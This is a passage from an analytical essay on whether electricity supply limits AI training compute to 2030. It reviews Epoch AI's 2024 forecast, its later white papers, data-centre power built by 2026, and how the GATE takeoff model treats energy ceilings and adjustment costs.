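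The estimates support this conclusion less firmly than its wording suggests. On a logarithmic scale, 2 × 10²⁹ is the midpoint of the range for distributed power. Taken at face value, the range implies roughly even odds that power would be sufficient. The central figures are slightly more favorable, with 8 GW available and 6 GW needed. To call the run likely, one also has to believe that the supply estimate is too low, as Epoch AI did.

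Power is more clearly a tighter limit than chip supply in the central case. Even at four times the H100's energy efficiency, 100 million H100-equivalents would need more than 40 GW, which is close to the top of the power range and five times the central estimate. Under the median forecast, a developer could therefore get far more chips than it could power for a single run. But the ranges for power and chips mostly overlap, and chips would become the tighter limit if data-centre capacity grew by more than about 26% a year instead of 15%.

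### Affordable power, fixed supply

Epoch AI's most consequential choice in the forecast was to hold the power supply at the level utilities and analysts already expected, even though it estimated that developers could easily afford more.

Epoch AI estimated that if developers paid for new gas-fired power stations themselves, power would add about 20% to the cost of their chips, or 40% by 2030. It assumed that a gas plant costs about $900 per kilowatt to build, or $2,500 with equipment to capture 95% of its carbon emissions. Running the plant costs about 4.5 cents per kilowatt-hour, and carbon capture adds around 4 cents. Epoch AI doubled this total to allow for a generous premium, which gives 17 cents, about twice what data centres were paying.

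Epoch AI estimated that the chips for the 2030 run would cost around $200 billion if the run lasted three months, so the power might cost another $80 billion. The $80 billion is probably too high, because it counts the whole cost of the power station against one generation of chips, and the station would outlast several. Solar power would look worse on the same accounting. It needs no fuel, but with batteries and enough extra panels to make up for nights and cloud, it costs more than $8,000 per kilowatt to build, or about $14,000 per H100, so a developer in a hurry might prefer gas.

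Gas and solar plants take less than two years to build, although permits add to that. Nuclear plants take an average of six to eight years worldwide, and the most recent American one took about 14. Between 2000 and 2010, the United States added a net 250 GW of gas capacity, an average of 25 GW a year. Epoch AI thought the industry could add 100 GW if it planned three to five years ahead.

Epoch AI doubted that the rest of the power system could keep up. A new plant needs a grid connection and often new transmission lines, which involve the five- and ten-year waits already described. The transformers that step voltage up and down could take two years to arrive. More gas plants would need more drilling and pipelines, and NextEra's chief executive thought pipelines would be a problem. Gas plants could also conflict with Google's and Microsoft's promises to be carbon neutral by 2030, because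 no one had yet used carbon capture on such plants at scale. Local opposition or slow permits could delay any of these projects.

The evidence for some of these obstacles is weaker than for others. Projects with a combined capacity of 1,480 GW were waiting for grid connections, more than the capacity of all existing American power stations, but developers eventually withdraw most applications, so the length of the queue is a poor measure of how much could be connected. *Powering Intelligence* (2024), a report from EPRI, a research institute that serves the electricity industry, estimates that new transmission takes four years or more, rather than ten. The grid would still lag behind data centres, which take only one or two years to build and connect.

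Given these doubts, Epoch AI assumed that supply would not exceed existing forecasts, and called the assumption conservative. The cap therefore depends on what utilities, analysts and regulators expected in 2024, rather than on a shortage of fuel, land or money.

Most of those forecasts were also forecasts of demand. Goldman Sachs, for example, predicted that American data centres would consume 400 terawatt-hours in 2030, based on how much electricity it thought they would want rather than the most they could obtain. Epoch AI used expected growth as a stand-in for possible growth, and gave this as a reason to think its estimate was low.

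The central assumption in Epoch AI's forecast, 15% growth a year, is the highest of EPRI's four scenarios for data-centre demand up to 2030. The others were 3.7%, 5% and 10%. EPRI intended the 15% scenario for a rapid spread of AI with little improvement in efficiency. At 5% growth, total capacity in 2030 would be about 54 GW, less than the 60 GW set aside for other uses. But 15% was cautious compared with recent growth in data-centre capacity, which was about 20% a year between 2019 and 2023, and with companies' plans to add 32% a year in 2024 and 2025.

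Forecasts like these can also change quickly. In 2022 Georgia Power announced that it needed 17 times more electricity than it had forecast 18 months earlier, because of new data centres and factories. EPRI's *Powering Intelligence 2026 FAQs* (2026) raised the institute's projections for 2030 by about 60%, mainly because companies had announced many new projects. *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026) forecasts 649 terawatt-hours in 2030, where Goldman Sachs had expected 400. A cap based on such forecasts rises when developers order more data centres, which a true power cap would not do.

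The choice also determines which constraint binds first. Suppose developers commissioned an extra 100 GW for AI, which Epoch AI considered possible with three to five years' notice. AI would then have 130 GW, and one company's 26% share would be 34 GW. That would support a run of about 1.2 × 10³⁰ FLOP, more than the 9 × 10²⁹ that the median chip supply allows, so chips would bind before power. Epoch AI acknowledged that power may be the easier of the two constraints to relax. Many companies can build power stations, but very few can package advanced chips.

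In August 2024 the end of the decade was more than five years away, long enough to plan and build new gas or solar plants. A power cap for 2030 therefore assumes that nobody would decide to build them soon, or that the grid would delay them. The same cap would be far more realistic for a takeoff that began without warning and lasted 18 months.

### A trend without feedback

The forecast tests whether a past trend can continue, and doesn't model takeoff. Its growth rates for power, chips and efficiency don't depend on how capable AI becomes, so it lacks Davidson's feedback loop. In the forecast, a run of 10²⁹ FLOP in 2029 would have no effect on how many power stations open in 2030. The closest thing to this loop is a correlation of 0.5 between growth in chip production and growth in data-centre power, which reflects the idea that people who invest heavily in one will also invest in the other.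 The forecast also counts only physical FLOP, so better software can't compensate for a power shortage the way it can in models of effective compute.

Even without feedback, the trend would be close to its limit by 2030, because the power needed by the largest run grows much faster than the power available to AI. Training compute rises 4.1-fold a year. Once the switch to 8-bit numbers is complete, better chips and longer runs offset a factor of about 1.5 a year, so the largest run needs about 2.7 times as much power each year. Supply for AI grows by 47% a year in the central case. The trend can continue to 2030 only because the largest run starts with about 1% of American AI power and can take a growing share of it. If the same assumptions held for one more year, the largest run in 2031 would need about 15 GW, while the best-supplied company would have about 11 GW.

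What happens then depends on how strongly investment responds, which the power model leaves out. Elsewhere in the forecast, Epoch AI argued that investors could justify spending trillions of dollars on AI that replaces workers, because it could capture part of the roughly $60 trillion the world pays in wages each year. In an appendix, Epoch AI made a rough estimate of how much consumption people would give up to bring full automation forward from 30 years away to 20. Assuming a 2% discount rate and an idealised economy in which automation makes consumption unlimited, they would give up 26% a year, or about $4.7 trillion in the United States.

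At $2,500 per kilowatt, one year of that sum would pay for nearly 1,900 GW of gas plants with carbon capture, more than one and a half times the country's generating capacity. No utility forecast from 2024 allows for growth on that scale, and builders couldn't put up that many plants in a year. To estimate how many they could build, a model needs an equation for power plant construction instead of a fixed growth rate.

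## Epoch AI's later estimates and the power built by 2026

Epoch AI's power estimates from the next two years contain no such equation. In mid-2025 it forecast how much power developers would want and left open whether they could get it. That December it argued that they could, at a higher price and after a short delay. By late 2026 developers had built enough data centres to test parts of the 2024 forecast.

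### The 2025 white paper: how much power developers would want

EPRI's *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a white paper that EPRI wrote with Epoch AI, forecasts the power of the largest training run from three growth rates:

growth in power = growth in training compute ÷ (growth in run length × growth in energy efficiency)

Historically, training compute had grown about fourfold a year, while training runs had become 26% longer and chips 40% more efficient each year. Together, these rates imply that the power used for training grew by a factor of 4 ÷ (1.26 × 1.4), or about 2.3, a year, close to the 2.2-fold annual growth that Epoch AI had measured since 2018.

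Epoch AI assumed that compute would keep growing 4.2-fold a year to 2030, but expected runs to lengthen by only 10–20% a year because many already lasted about 100 days and developers were releasing new models every few months. It assumed that efficiency would improve by 33% a year at the low end and 52% at the high end. The higher figure includes a doubling from 8-bit arithmetic, spread over five years. Using a simulation across these ranges, Epoch AI estimated that power would grow 2.2- to 2.9-fold a year. The largest run, which needed about 100 MW in early 2025, would need 1 to 2 GW in 2028 and 4 to 16 GW in 2030.

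This calculation assumes that developers keep compute growing and find whatever power that takes. EPRI and Epoch AI warned that the three rates may depend on one another. If runs stop getting longer, for example, developers might accept slower growth in compute instead of building larger clusters.

A power cap would require solving the equation for compute. If power could only double each year, 15% longer runs and 40% better chips would let compute grow 3.2-fold a year. A breakthrough in efficiency would then speed up training rather than save electricity. But the white paper does not model limits on power supply, and EPRI and Epoch AI were unsure whether 10 GW training runs would be feasible by 2030, even across many sites.

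For total capacity, they assumed that AI used 10 GW worldwide in 2025, half of it in the United States, and projected this forward in four ways:

| Basis of the projection | Growth per year | US AI capacity in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Installed Nvidia computing power, adjusted for efficiency gains | 64% | 60 GW |
| Rapid expansion of chip production | 70% | 70 GW |
| Investment keeps growing as in 2025 | 40% | 50 GW |
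| Investment grows as Bloomberg Intelligence forecast | 5% | 30 GW |

(In the last two rows, the percentage is the growth of annual spending. Even constant spending would add about 10 GW a year worldwide.)

These projections all start from expected chips and spending, rather than from power stations, and estimate how much power those would require. Only the most pessimistic is as low as the 30 GW available for AI in the 2024 forecast. Anthropic's *Build AI in America* (2025) was more bullish, forecasting that American AI would need at least 50 GW by 2028.

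How much of this goes to a single training run depends on how developers divide their computing, and there is little evidence on that. OpenAI's projected spending for 2024 was $3 billion on training, $2 billion on running models and $1 billion on research computing. Google reported in 2022 that running models took 60% of its machine-learning energy, and Facebook reported that running models took 70% of its AI power capacity. Epoch AI did not predict how the current split, roughly a third each for training, experiments and running models, would change.

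### Power as a possible limit in *AI in 2030*

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, commissioned by Google DeepMind, came out a month later. The power used by frontier training runs has grown 2.1-fold a year, and the report extends that trend to about 10 GW in 2030. Total AI power grows more slowly, at about 1.6-fold a year, so the largest run takes a rising share of it. In 2025, a frontier run used about 2.5% of the world's installed AI computing capacity while it lasted. If total AI power capacity passes 100 GW by 2030, as the white paper projects, a 10 GW run would use nearly 10% of it.

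Epoch AI still counted shortages of chips or energy among the most credible reasons the trend might slow, and thought training runs needing more than a few gigawatts might prove "logistically unachievable by 2030". But it also noted that developers had begun to spread training over several sites and could install solar panels with batteries or gas generators without waiting for the grid. It expected the largest runs to reach at least several gigawatts.

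(One calculation in the report shows how uncertain the totals were. It starts from 10 terawatt-hours of AI electricity use in 2023, doubles this every year and arrives at 640 terawatt-hours in 2030. Seven doublings would give 1,280.)

### Can developers buy their way past the grid?

Three months later, Epoch AI's *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?* (2025) took a firmer position. US electricity supply had barely grown in decades, which many commentators took as evidence that the country can't build power stations. Epoch AI replied that demand had barely grown either. A shortage should have raised prices, but after adjusting for inflation they had stayed about the same for twenty years.

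Epoch AI expected American AI to need 30 to 80 GW by 2030 and tested its argument against 100 GW, about a tenth of the country's peak capacity. Adding 100 GW in four or five years would require capacity to grow 2 to 3% a year, a rate the United States last reached around the 1980s.

Epoch AI's argument is mainly about cost. In a frontier data centre, chips cost about ten times as much as power. Tripling the price of power would raise the combined cost of chips and power by only 18%, and a company willing to buy the chips would presumably pay it. It could spend the extra money on generating electricity on site, or it could agree to use less power when the grid is busiest. Epoch AI cites a study estimating that data centres could draw on 76 GW of spare grid capacity if they cut their annual consumption by 0.25% in this way. Epoch AI concluded that power shortages would probably add months to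 construction times, but not years.

Other figures support the claim about cost. SemiAnalysis, a firm that researches chips and data centres, estimates that a power plant for an off-grid data centre costs about $5 billion per gigawatt of computing equipment. Epoch AI (2026) estimates that Colossus 2, a 1.5 GW data centre in Memphis, will cost $58 billion, or about $38 billion per gigawatt. SemiAnalysis also says that a gigawatt can earn $100 billion a year from running models. That can't be typical, since 30 GW of AI capacity would then earn $3 trillion a year, but even $10 billion a year per gigawatt would cover the price of the plant in six months.

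All this shows that developers would pay for power, but several analysts doubt that anyone could deliver it in time. *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes waits of up to seven years for power in Northern Virginia. It also reports that the largest cloud companies could not get enough electricity even for the chips they already had. Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can’t plug in* reports that the median wait to connect a new power plant to the grid rose from under 20 months in 2005 to 55 months in 2023. Rabobank, a Dutch bank, compares grid waits of 36 to 84 months with the 12 to 24 months it takes to build a data centre.

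Developers who generate power on site avoid the wait for a grid connection, but they have to wait for equipment. GE Vernova, one of the three largest makers of gas turbines, had orders into 2028, and only a small part of them were for data centres. If American customers keep their present shares of revenue at GE Vernova and Siemens, they will get about 70 GW of the turbines those companies plan to build between 2026 and 2030, for all uses, not only data centres. While production is fixed, higher bids change who gets the turbines but not how many are built. Power would then limit how much the industry as a whole could build, even though each developer would face only a high price.

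Epoch AI answered that AI companies could buy turbines that other customers had ordered, and that manufacturers could expand much further, since their planned investment is tiny compared with spending on chips. Buying ordered turbines could help quickly, but only to a limited extent, and expanding manufacturing takes time.

The estimate of a few months also depends on what developers order. Small turbines take 18 to 24 months to arrive and start up, so a developer who orders them when construction begins would be delayed by at most a year, and possibly not at all. Large, more efficient plants take 36 to 48 months, which would mean a delay of one to three years. Developers in a hurry are therefore paying more for less efficient equipment, as Epoch AI expected.

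### From a cap to a cost

Epoch AI now treats power as a source of cost and delay for the United States as a whole up to 2030. In 2024 it had assumed, as a precaution, that supply would match forecasts, but by the end of 2025 it expected developers to pay for more.

Epoch AI still has some reservations. In its article *What you need to know about AI energy use*, Ostrovsky (2026) answered "Probably" to the question of whether American power supply would keep up, and noted that a shortage of grid connections had already pushed companies towards on-site gas. There is still something like a cap on the power available at a single site. The largest American power station can generate about 7 GW, less than a 10 GW training run would need, so a developer would have to link several sites.

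Epoch AI's new position is closest to the adjustment cost described earlier, but Epoch AI has not estimated how fast the price of power rises as developers demand more at once. Without that estimate, a modeller can include the higher price but not the delay.

If power is only a cost, the budget sets the limit on computing. Epoch AI has therefore turned to finance. Its *AI data centers* lists a June 2026 analysis that found the capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle on track to exceed the cash from their operations by the third quarter of the year. It also lists an August study of Anthropic that concluded financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle.

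### What developers had built by late 2026

The largest AI data centre in September 2026 was Colossus 2, which belongs to SpaceXAI, formerly xAI. It had about 946 MW of IT power, which is the power for computing hardware alone. By November, Amazon's New Carlisle site in Indiana had overtaken it with 1,037 MW, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026).

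The order is uncertain, because about one in five of Epoch AI's estimates is probably off by more than a factor of 1.4. It also depends on whether the comparison uses IT power alone or includes cooling and other loads. To include them, Epoch AI normally multiplies IT power by 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for others. New Carlisle would then need about 1.2 GW and Colossus 2 about 1.3 GW.

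The 2024 forecast gave a range of 1 to 5 GW for one campus in 2030, counting the power of the whole facility. Developers reached the bottom of that range more than three years early. They have also kept fairly close to their own schedules. The white paper lists a plan by OpenAI and Oracle to have 1.2 GW at Abilene, Texas, in 2026. In November the site had 824 MW of IT power, or roughly 1 to 1.15 GW in total.

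Epoch AI's *AI energy use* reports that the record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. The largest site under construction, Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin, should have about 2.3 GW of IT power in the second quarter of 2028, below the roughly 3.6 GW implied by the trend. Epoch AI counts planned sites only once construction has started, so a larger one could still appear.

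Epoch AI found that computing capacity at the largest site has doubled faster, every seven months. Together the two trends imply that computing per watt has risen by about 43% a year. The 28% assumed in the 2024 forecast now looks somewhat low for the leading sites.

The forecast's assumption about training compute has held for the models whose training compute is known. Grok 3, which xAI released in February 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train, 20 times as much as GPT-4 two years earlier. The white paper names Grok 3 and Grok 4 as the most power-intensive training runs up to August 2025, at about 150 MW, compared with 22 MW for GPT-4.

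Developers rarely publish such figures, so one can only estimate the power of the largest runs since then. At the white paper's growth rates, a run in November 2026 would need about 400 to 650 MW. The largest sites have about twice that, but a single run may not get all of it. Several companies share Colossus 2, for example.

Chip supply has also grown about as expected. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Part of this growth comes from faster chips. Nvidia's B200 is about 2.3 times as fast as the H100, which came out two years earlier, so speed rose by about 50% a year. If that gain is typical, the number of chips sold has grown by about two thirds a year, close to the middle of the range that Epoch AI assumed in 2024.

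### Where the 2024 forecast went wrong

The forecast underestimated total power for AI. In its central case, American AI capacity would grow by 47% a year, from 3 GW at the end of 2023 to about 6.5 GW at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's later estimate for the end of 2025 is about 30 GW worldwide. If the United States had between half and three quarters of that, it had 15 to 22 GW, at least half of the forecast's figure for 2030.

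Some of this difference comes from how capacity was counted. The white paper had put worldwide capacity at 10 GW earlier in 2025, and growth of 60–70% would have raised that to only about 17 GW in a year. For the newer estimate, Epoch AI counted the chips sold by the five largest manufacturers and multiplied their power draw by 2.5 to cover the rest of the facility. Counted the same way, the 2023 starting point might also have been higher than 3 GW.

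The 30 GW is also the power those chips would need, not a measurement of what they use. If companies are storing chips they can't plug in, as CSIS claims, the estimate includes them. The sites that Epoch AI tracks with satellite images and permits hold an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing, so most of the chips are in places it has not identified.

Even so, 30 GW for American AI in 2030 now looks far too low. The computing capacity sold is growing 2.5-fold a year while efficiency improves by 40%, so the power needs of new chips are growing about 1.8-fold a year, well above the forecast's 1.47. Ostrovsky thinks American AI could reach 100 GW by the end of the decade if trends continue. By the forecast's arithmetic, one developer could then power a training run of about 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP, as large as the median estimate of chip supply would allow.

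The expected rise in the relative cost of energy hasn't happened either. The 2024 forecast projected that computing per dollar would improve faster than computing per watt. The white paper instead puts the gains at about 30% a year per dollar and 40% a year per watt, and treats power per dollar as roughly constant. If that continues, a takeoff model that includes energy in the price of chips doesn't need to raise energy's share of that price over time.

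A third assumption now looks wrong in the other direction. The forecast assumed that the best-supplied company could use 80% of its AI power for one training run. According to Ostrovsky, final training runs account for less than a quarter of research and development computing at OpenAI and at two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. If research and development takes two thirds of all computing, final runs get at most a sixth of the total. That figure is a share of spending over time. A run could use a much larger share of a company's power while it lasts, but 80% still looks high.

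### What 2026 can't settle

It is too early to judge the assumption that training runs would lengthen to about seven months by 2030. Grok 3's training may have taken about 120 days, and the longest disclosed run among recent large models, for Falcon-180B, took 180 days. The forecast's central case also requires a gigawatt-scale run across distant sites, and no developer has disclosed one.

The forecast's main conclusion, that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would be feasible by 2030, is also still unresolved. Such a run would use 500 times as much compute as Grok 3's training, so reaching it would require compute to grow about 3.5-fold a year for five years.

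Spending in 2026 will be the next test of whether power is a cap or a cost. Rabobank expects the five largest cloud companies to invest $745 billion to $775 billion that year. At the white paper's rate of about 10 GW for $371 billion, that would pay for roughly 20 GW, though some of the money will go to other things. Most of that capacity should be running by 2028 if power is mainly a cost, but some of the chips will still lack electricity if it is a cap.

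## GATE: a planetary ceiling on computation

In March 2025 Epoch AI published GATE (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous), a full takeoff model. Epoch AI's forecasts extrapolate investment in AI, whereas GATE calculates it from how much AI could be worth. GATE also puts an upper limit on computation, based on how much heat the Earth can shed. This limit is so high that it has almost no effect before AI has automated the whole economy.

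### Three modules and a planner

*GATE* is an integrated assessment model, the kind climate economists use to combine a physical process and the economy in one set of equations. Its three modules cover computing, automation and production.

In the computing module, money buys chips or pays for research. Hardware research increases the computing that a dollar of new chips provides, while software research makes both old and new chips more useful. Both kinds of research follow equations like Davidson's, in which ideas become harder to find. Progress also slows as hardware and software approach their maximum efficiencies, which by default are 100,000 and 10,000 times their 2025 levels, respectively.

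The automation module converts effective compute into the share of tasks that AI can do. This share starts at 10%, begins to rise once the largest training run passes a threshold, and reaches 100% at about 3 × 10³⁶ effective FLOP, an estimate from Bio Anchors. Developers can replace some of this training with inference, the computing used to run a trained model. With the most inference GATE allows, a training run of 10³⁴ effective FLOP is enough for AI to do every task. Inference also determines how many "digital workers" the economy has.

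The production module calculates world output:

output = A × T^(1 − α − μ) × K^α × F^μ

T is the combined labour of people and AI, K is physical capital such as machines and buildings, and F is a resource in fixed supply. A is the general level of technology, which GATE holds constant. α and μ measure how strongly output depends on K and F. The elasticity of substitution between tasks is about 0.6, so the tasks that AI can't do hold back total output.

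A single planner makes all the decisions, with the aim of making an average household as well off as possible over its future. Each year the planner divides output between consumption, chips, hardware research, software research and other capital. Electricity isn't on this list, so in GATE a chip costs nothing to run once someone has bought it. (This hardly affects the cost of computing. At ten cents a kilowatt-hour, an H100 uses about $1,500 of electricity a year, 4% of the $40,000 that GATE assumes for its price.)

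The planner also knows in advance how much computing full automation will take. If GATE included power stations, the planner would order them years before AI needed them. Real investors are less certain, so adding power stations without changing the planner would probably understate power shortages.

### Growth of 23% a year

With the default settings, growth accelerates very quickly. When Epoch AI released *GATE*, it reported that automation would raise annual economic growth to 2–20 times its recent average of about 3%. The model's planner immediately invests about 20% of world output in AI.

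In *AI and explosive growth redux*, Potlogea and Ho (2025) report that in GATE, the optimal investment in AI in 2025 is $25 trillion, and growth could exceed 20% a year once AI has automated 30% of tasks. GATE's default forecast for 2027 is 23% growth, which they consider extremely unlikely.

GATE does not model electricity, an omission that could matter at this level of investment. At $38 billion per gigawatt, the estimated cost of Colossus 2, $25 trillion would pay for about 660 GW of data centres, far more than average US generation. The planner gets much less computing than that for the money, but only because GATE makes rapid expansion expensive.

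Epoch AI built three optional additions to GATE to make its results less extreme. One makes research less rewarding for investors, one makes investors doubt that full automation is possible, and one prevents workers from moving to new tasks when AI automates their old ones. With all three, economic growth is still 12% a year when AI has automated 40% of tasks, and it passes 30% around full automation.

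None of the additions concerns energy. Potlogea and Ho worried that continuing to add bottlenecks would amount to forcing the model to give a particular answer. That concern is reasonable for bottlenecks that modellers choose for their effect on growth, but it applies less to electricity, because modellers can estimate how fast power stations get built without considering how the estimate affects growth.

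### The ceiling

GATE applies its limit to the world's stock of physical computing, Q, measured by how many FLOP it can perform in a year:

usable computing = Q ÷ (Q/C + 1)

C is the ceiling on usable computing, however large Q becomes. Nearly all of Q is usable when Q is much smaller than C, and half of it is usable when Q equals C.

Epoch AI set C, the ceiling on computation, at 2 × 10³⁸ FLOP a year. Chips turn the electricity they use into heat, and too much heat would damage the environment. Epoch AI estimated that the Earth sheds about 5 × 10²⁴ joules of heat a year and allowed computing to use 1% of that, or 5 × 10²² joules. It multiplied this by 4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per joule, roughly the highest efficiency it expects from the kind of transistor in today's chips.

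Both numbers are far beyond present technology. Using 5 × 10²² joules a year means an average power of about 1,600 terawatts, or 1.6 million gigawatts. That is 100 times as much energy as the world uses now for all purposes. The assumed efficiency is more than 3,000 times that of an H100 with its share of cooling and other equipment. (Some of that comes from lower precision, since Epoch AI's limit is for 4-bit numbers and the H100 figure is for 8-bit. At equal precision, the improvement would be about 800-fold.)

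One per cent is a sensible allowance if the concern is heat. The heat a body radiates rises with the fourth power of its temperature, so the Earth would have to warm by about 0.75°C to shed 1% more, ignoring further effects on the climate. Solar panels on the ground would cause less warming than that, because most of the sunlight they absorb would have become heat anyway.

100 GW of H100s could perform about 3.7 × 10³⁰ FLOP a year, or about one 50-millionth of the ceiling. At that scale, the formula reduces usable computing by two parts in 100 million. If physical computing grew fivefold every year from there, it would reach the ceiling in 11 years.

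Full automation requires much less computing than the ceiling. Even if software never improved and developers did the entire 3 × 10³⁶ FLOP of training in a single year, with no help from extra inference, the ceiling would remove only about 1.6% of their computing. Running the AI afterwards takes less. GATE assumes that a digital worker needs at least 10¹⁵ FLOP a year for the easiest task and 10²⁴ for the hardest. At the average requirement across all tasks, matching the world's 3.6 billion workers would take about 1.7 × 10³² FLOP a year, less than a millionth of the ceiling.

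At the default settings, the ceiling can't slow the transition to full automation. It could if training took 10⁴¹ FLOP, the highest requirement GATE allows, and software barely improved.

Ordinary power supply could matter much sooner. Full automation requires a training run of at least 10³⁴ effective FLOP. If software were 100 times better than in 2025 and chips were ten times as efficient as an H100, that run would need about 270 GW for a year, more than half of average US generation. Using the AI widely would take far more power, because an AI with so little training needs a lot of inference for hard tasks. If software reached GATE's default limit of 10,000 times better, the training run would need less than 3 GW for a year. The importance of power supply therefore depends heavily on software, but GATE does not compare these requirements with the electricity available.

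Users can lower the ceiling, but not far enough to represent a real power shortage. The lowest setting is 8.6 × 10³⁴ FLOP a year, which assumes that AI can use as much energy as the whole world does today, on chips over 100 times as efficient as an H100. This setting could still reduce computing late in the transition. If software were 100 times better and developers did all 3 × 10³⁶ effective FLOP of training in one year, the ceiling would remove about a quarter of their computing. Representing a limit of 100 GW at H100 efficiency would require a ceiling 23,000 times lower than the lowest setting.

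The formula itself would suit a power limit quite well. It is equivalent to

1 ÷ usable computing = 1/Q + 1/C

which has the same form as Cunningham and colleagues' example of two algorithms that are both necessary. The elasticity of substitution is again one half, this time between chips and the capacity to run them. A modeller could replace the fixed C with available power multiplied by FLOP per joule, so that it rises as people build power stations and improve chips. The curve would be too pessimistic near the limit, though. With 100 GW of power and exactly enough chips to use it, the formula would make only half the chips usable.

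### The cost of expanding quickly

GATE's adjustment costs have a much larger effect. Let x be the computing added in a year as a fraction of the existing stock. The equation for these costs can then be written as

actual cost ÷ normal cost = ((a × x + 1)^χ − 1) ÷ (χ × a × x)

The parameter a is the time needed to expand without much extra cost, two years by default. χ controls how steeply costs rise, and its default is 4. These settings give:

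| Computing added in a year | Cost compared with normal |
|---|---|
| 10% of the existing stock | 1.3 times |
| 30% | 2.3 times |
| 50% | 3.8 times |
| 100% | 10 times |
| 200% | 39 times |
| 400% | 205 times |

About 30% of the stock wears out each year, so even keeping it constant costs more than twice the normal price.

GATE treats energy as something between a cost and a cap. Once expansion is fast, doubling spending adds only about 20% more new computing, and getting twice as much takes about 16 times the spending.

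Epoch AI based these costs mainly on chip manufacturing. The two-year timescale comes from a study of 635 chip factories, which took an average of 1.6 to 2.2 years, depending on the region, to go from the start of construction to production. Epoch AI had less evidence for χ. Economists often use 2 for ordinary capital, but Epoch AI chose a higher value because chips depend on specialised machines and materials that are hard to produce quickly. It also mentions the time needed to build data centres, but not the time needed to build power stations or grid connections.

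Recent experience suggests that the default costs are too steep. Sales of AI computing have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the stock has grown at the same rate, developers have been adding about 150% to it each year, which by GATE's formula should cost 21 times the normal price. Instead, computing per dollar has continued to improve by about 30% a year. The mismatch arises partly because GATE uses the market price of an H100 as its normal price, although developers were already expanding rapidly when they paid it. But they were spending a small fraction of world output, and costs could rise more sharply if they tried to spend 20%.

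These costs might still serve as a proxy for slow power construction, because their timescale is about right. The default of two years is close to the wait for small gas turbines, and the maximum of four years is close to the wait for large plants. The four-year setting would raise the cost of doubling the stock in a year from 10 times normal to 39 times.

But the formula bases the extra cost on growth in FLOP, not growth in power use. If computing grows by 150% in a year and chips become 40% more energy-efficient, the power required grows by only 79%. GATE applies the same extra cost however efficient the new chips are. A developer who doubled its computing entirely through better energy efficiency would pay ten times the normal price, even though it needed no new power.

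The formula also depends only on percentage growth. Adding 50% to a 10 GW stock takes 5 GW of new power, and adding 50% to a 300 GW stock takes 150 GW, but in GATE both expansions cost 3.8 times the normal price. A power industry that added an average of 25 GW of gas capacity a year in its busiest recent decade could manage the first but not the second. A better substitute would base costs on the new power required relative to what the industry can build.

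Finally, GATE includes the extra expense of expanding computing quickly but not the time construction takes. In the model, spending more brings computing immediately, even though a new power station supplies no electricity until it is built.

*GATE* lists energy limitations among the model's constraints in its overview. Epoch AI is more cautious in the conclusion, where it says that adjustment costs don't fully capture the constraint of electricity supply and proposes to model it explicitly in future.

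### The price of electricity

Energy enters GATE in one other way, through the maximum efficiency of hardware. Epoch AI calculated how much computing a dollar could buy if electricity were the only cost. It assumed 5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per joule and a fall in the price of electricity from ten cents to one cent per kilowatt-hour, which gives about 10²⁴ FLOP per dollar. Spreading the cost over ten years gives the limit of 10²³ FLOP a year for each dollar of hardware.

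If electricity stayed at ten cents, ten times the price Epoch AI assumed, the limit would be ten times lower, but takeoff would not slow much. Hardware research slows gradually as efficiency approaches the limit. Once hardware was 100 times better than in 2025, research would produce gains at 50% of its unrestricted rate instead of 60%.

### Resources in fixed supply

F, the fixed resource in the production equation, could represent land or natural resources, including energy. By default μ is zero, which removes F from the equation, but users can raise μ to as much as 0.3.

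Even at a μ of 0.3, a fixed resource slows growth without stopping it. If labour and capital both increased 1,000-fold, output would rise about 126-fold (1,000^0.7). At a μ of 0.05, it would rise about 700-fold. The equation has an elasticity of substitution of one, so enough labour and capital can make up for any shortage of the resource.

This result depends heavily on the elasticity. If the resource started out as important as it is when μ is 0.05, but the elasticity were one half, output could never exceed 20 times its starting level, however much labour and capital people added. So if energy is hard to replace, the choice of equation matters far more than the value of μ.

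F is also a poor description of energy for two other reasons. It never grows, whereas the energy supply can grow as people build power stations. It also limits the production of goods in general, not computing in particular, so a shortage of F would reduce the money available for chips but would not leave any chips without power.

A fixed resource matters more after full automation. The planner could otherwise keep expanding digital labour and capital together, and growth would approach a constant rate. A fixed resource makes each round of expansion add proportionally less, and growth gradually slows.

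Technological progress can offset this. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, analyse an economy whose output is A × K^β, where K now includes everything that people can produce more of, AI labour among it, and research raises A. They show that growth accelerates if

r + β > 1

where r plays the same role as in Davidson's equation for research: each doubling of research effort doubles A about r times. For the American economy as a whole, Erdil and Besiroglu use an estimate of 0.32, so growth accelerates if β is more than 0.68. A fixed resource with exponent μ reduces β to 1 − μ. Growth would therefore still accelerate at a μ of 0.3, GATE's highest setting, provided that other inputs could substitute for the resource as easily as this equation assumes.

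GATE leaves out this effect because it holds A constant. Epoch AI explained that letting A grow could make growth accelerate without limit, and that the model would then probably need explicit limits on energy, heat and raw materials. Other growth models have the same difficulty. Erdil and Besiroglu cite a 2020 review by Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek that covers models whose predictions range from moderate acceleration to output that approaches infinity in finite time. Real output can't become infinite, but we can't infer from that alone when resource limits would begin to slow growth.

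Erdil and Besiroglu list energy among the inputs that could hold growth back because people can't increase them quickly. But they found that people who cite physical limits or fixed resources rarely give convincing calculations of how much growth those limits would allow.

Their simplest model has no technological progress, so growth comes only from investment in AI workers and capital. They estimate that hardware equivalent to a human brain costs about $15,000. By a rough calculation, growth in the model can exceed 30% a year at that price if people save about a fifth of their income. The model is supposed to count electricity as well as computing, but the $15,000 is based only on hardware prices.

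One H100 provides about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second with 16-bit numbers, the same as the estimate of the brain's computing speed, at around 1.7 kilowatts. Matching the American workforce of 165 million would take about 280 GW, well over half of average US generation. After that, the number of digital workers could grow by 30% a year without using more electricity, as long as chips became 40% more efficient each year. But the factories and machines they worked with would also have to grow by 30% a year, and those would need energy too.

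### What the reviewers and users found

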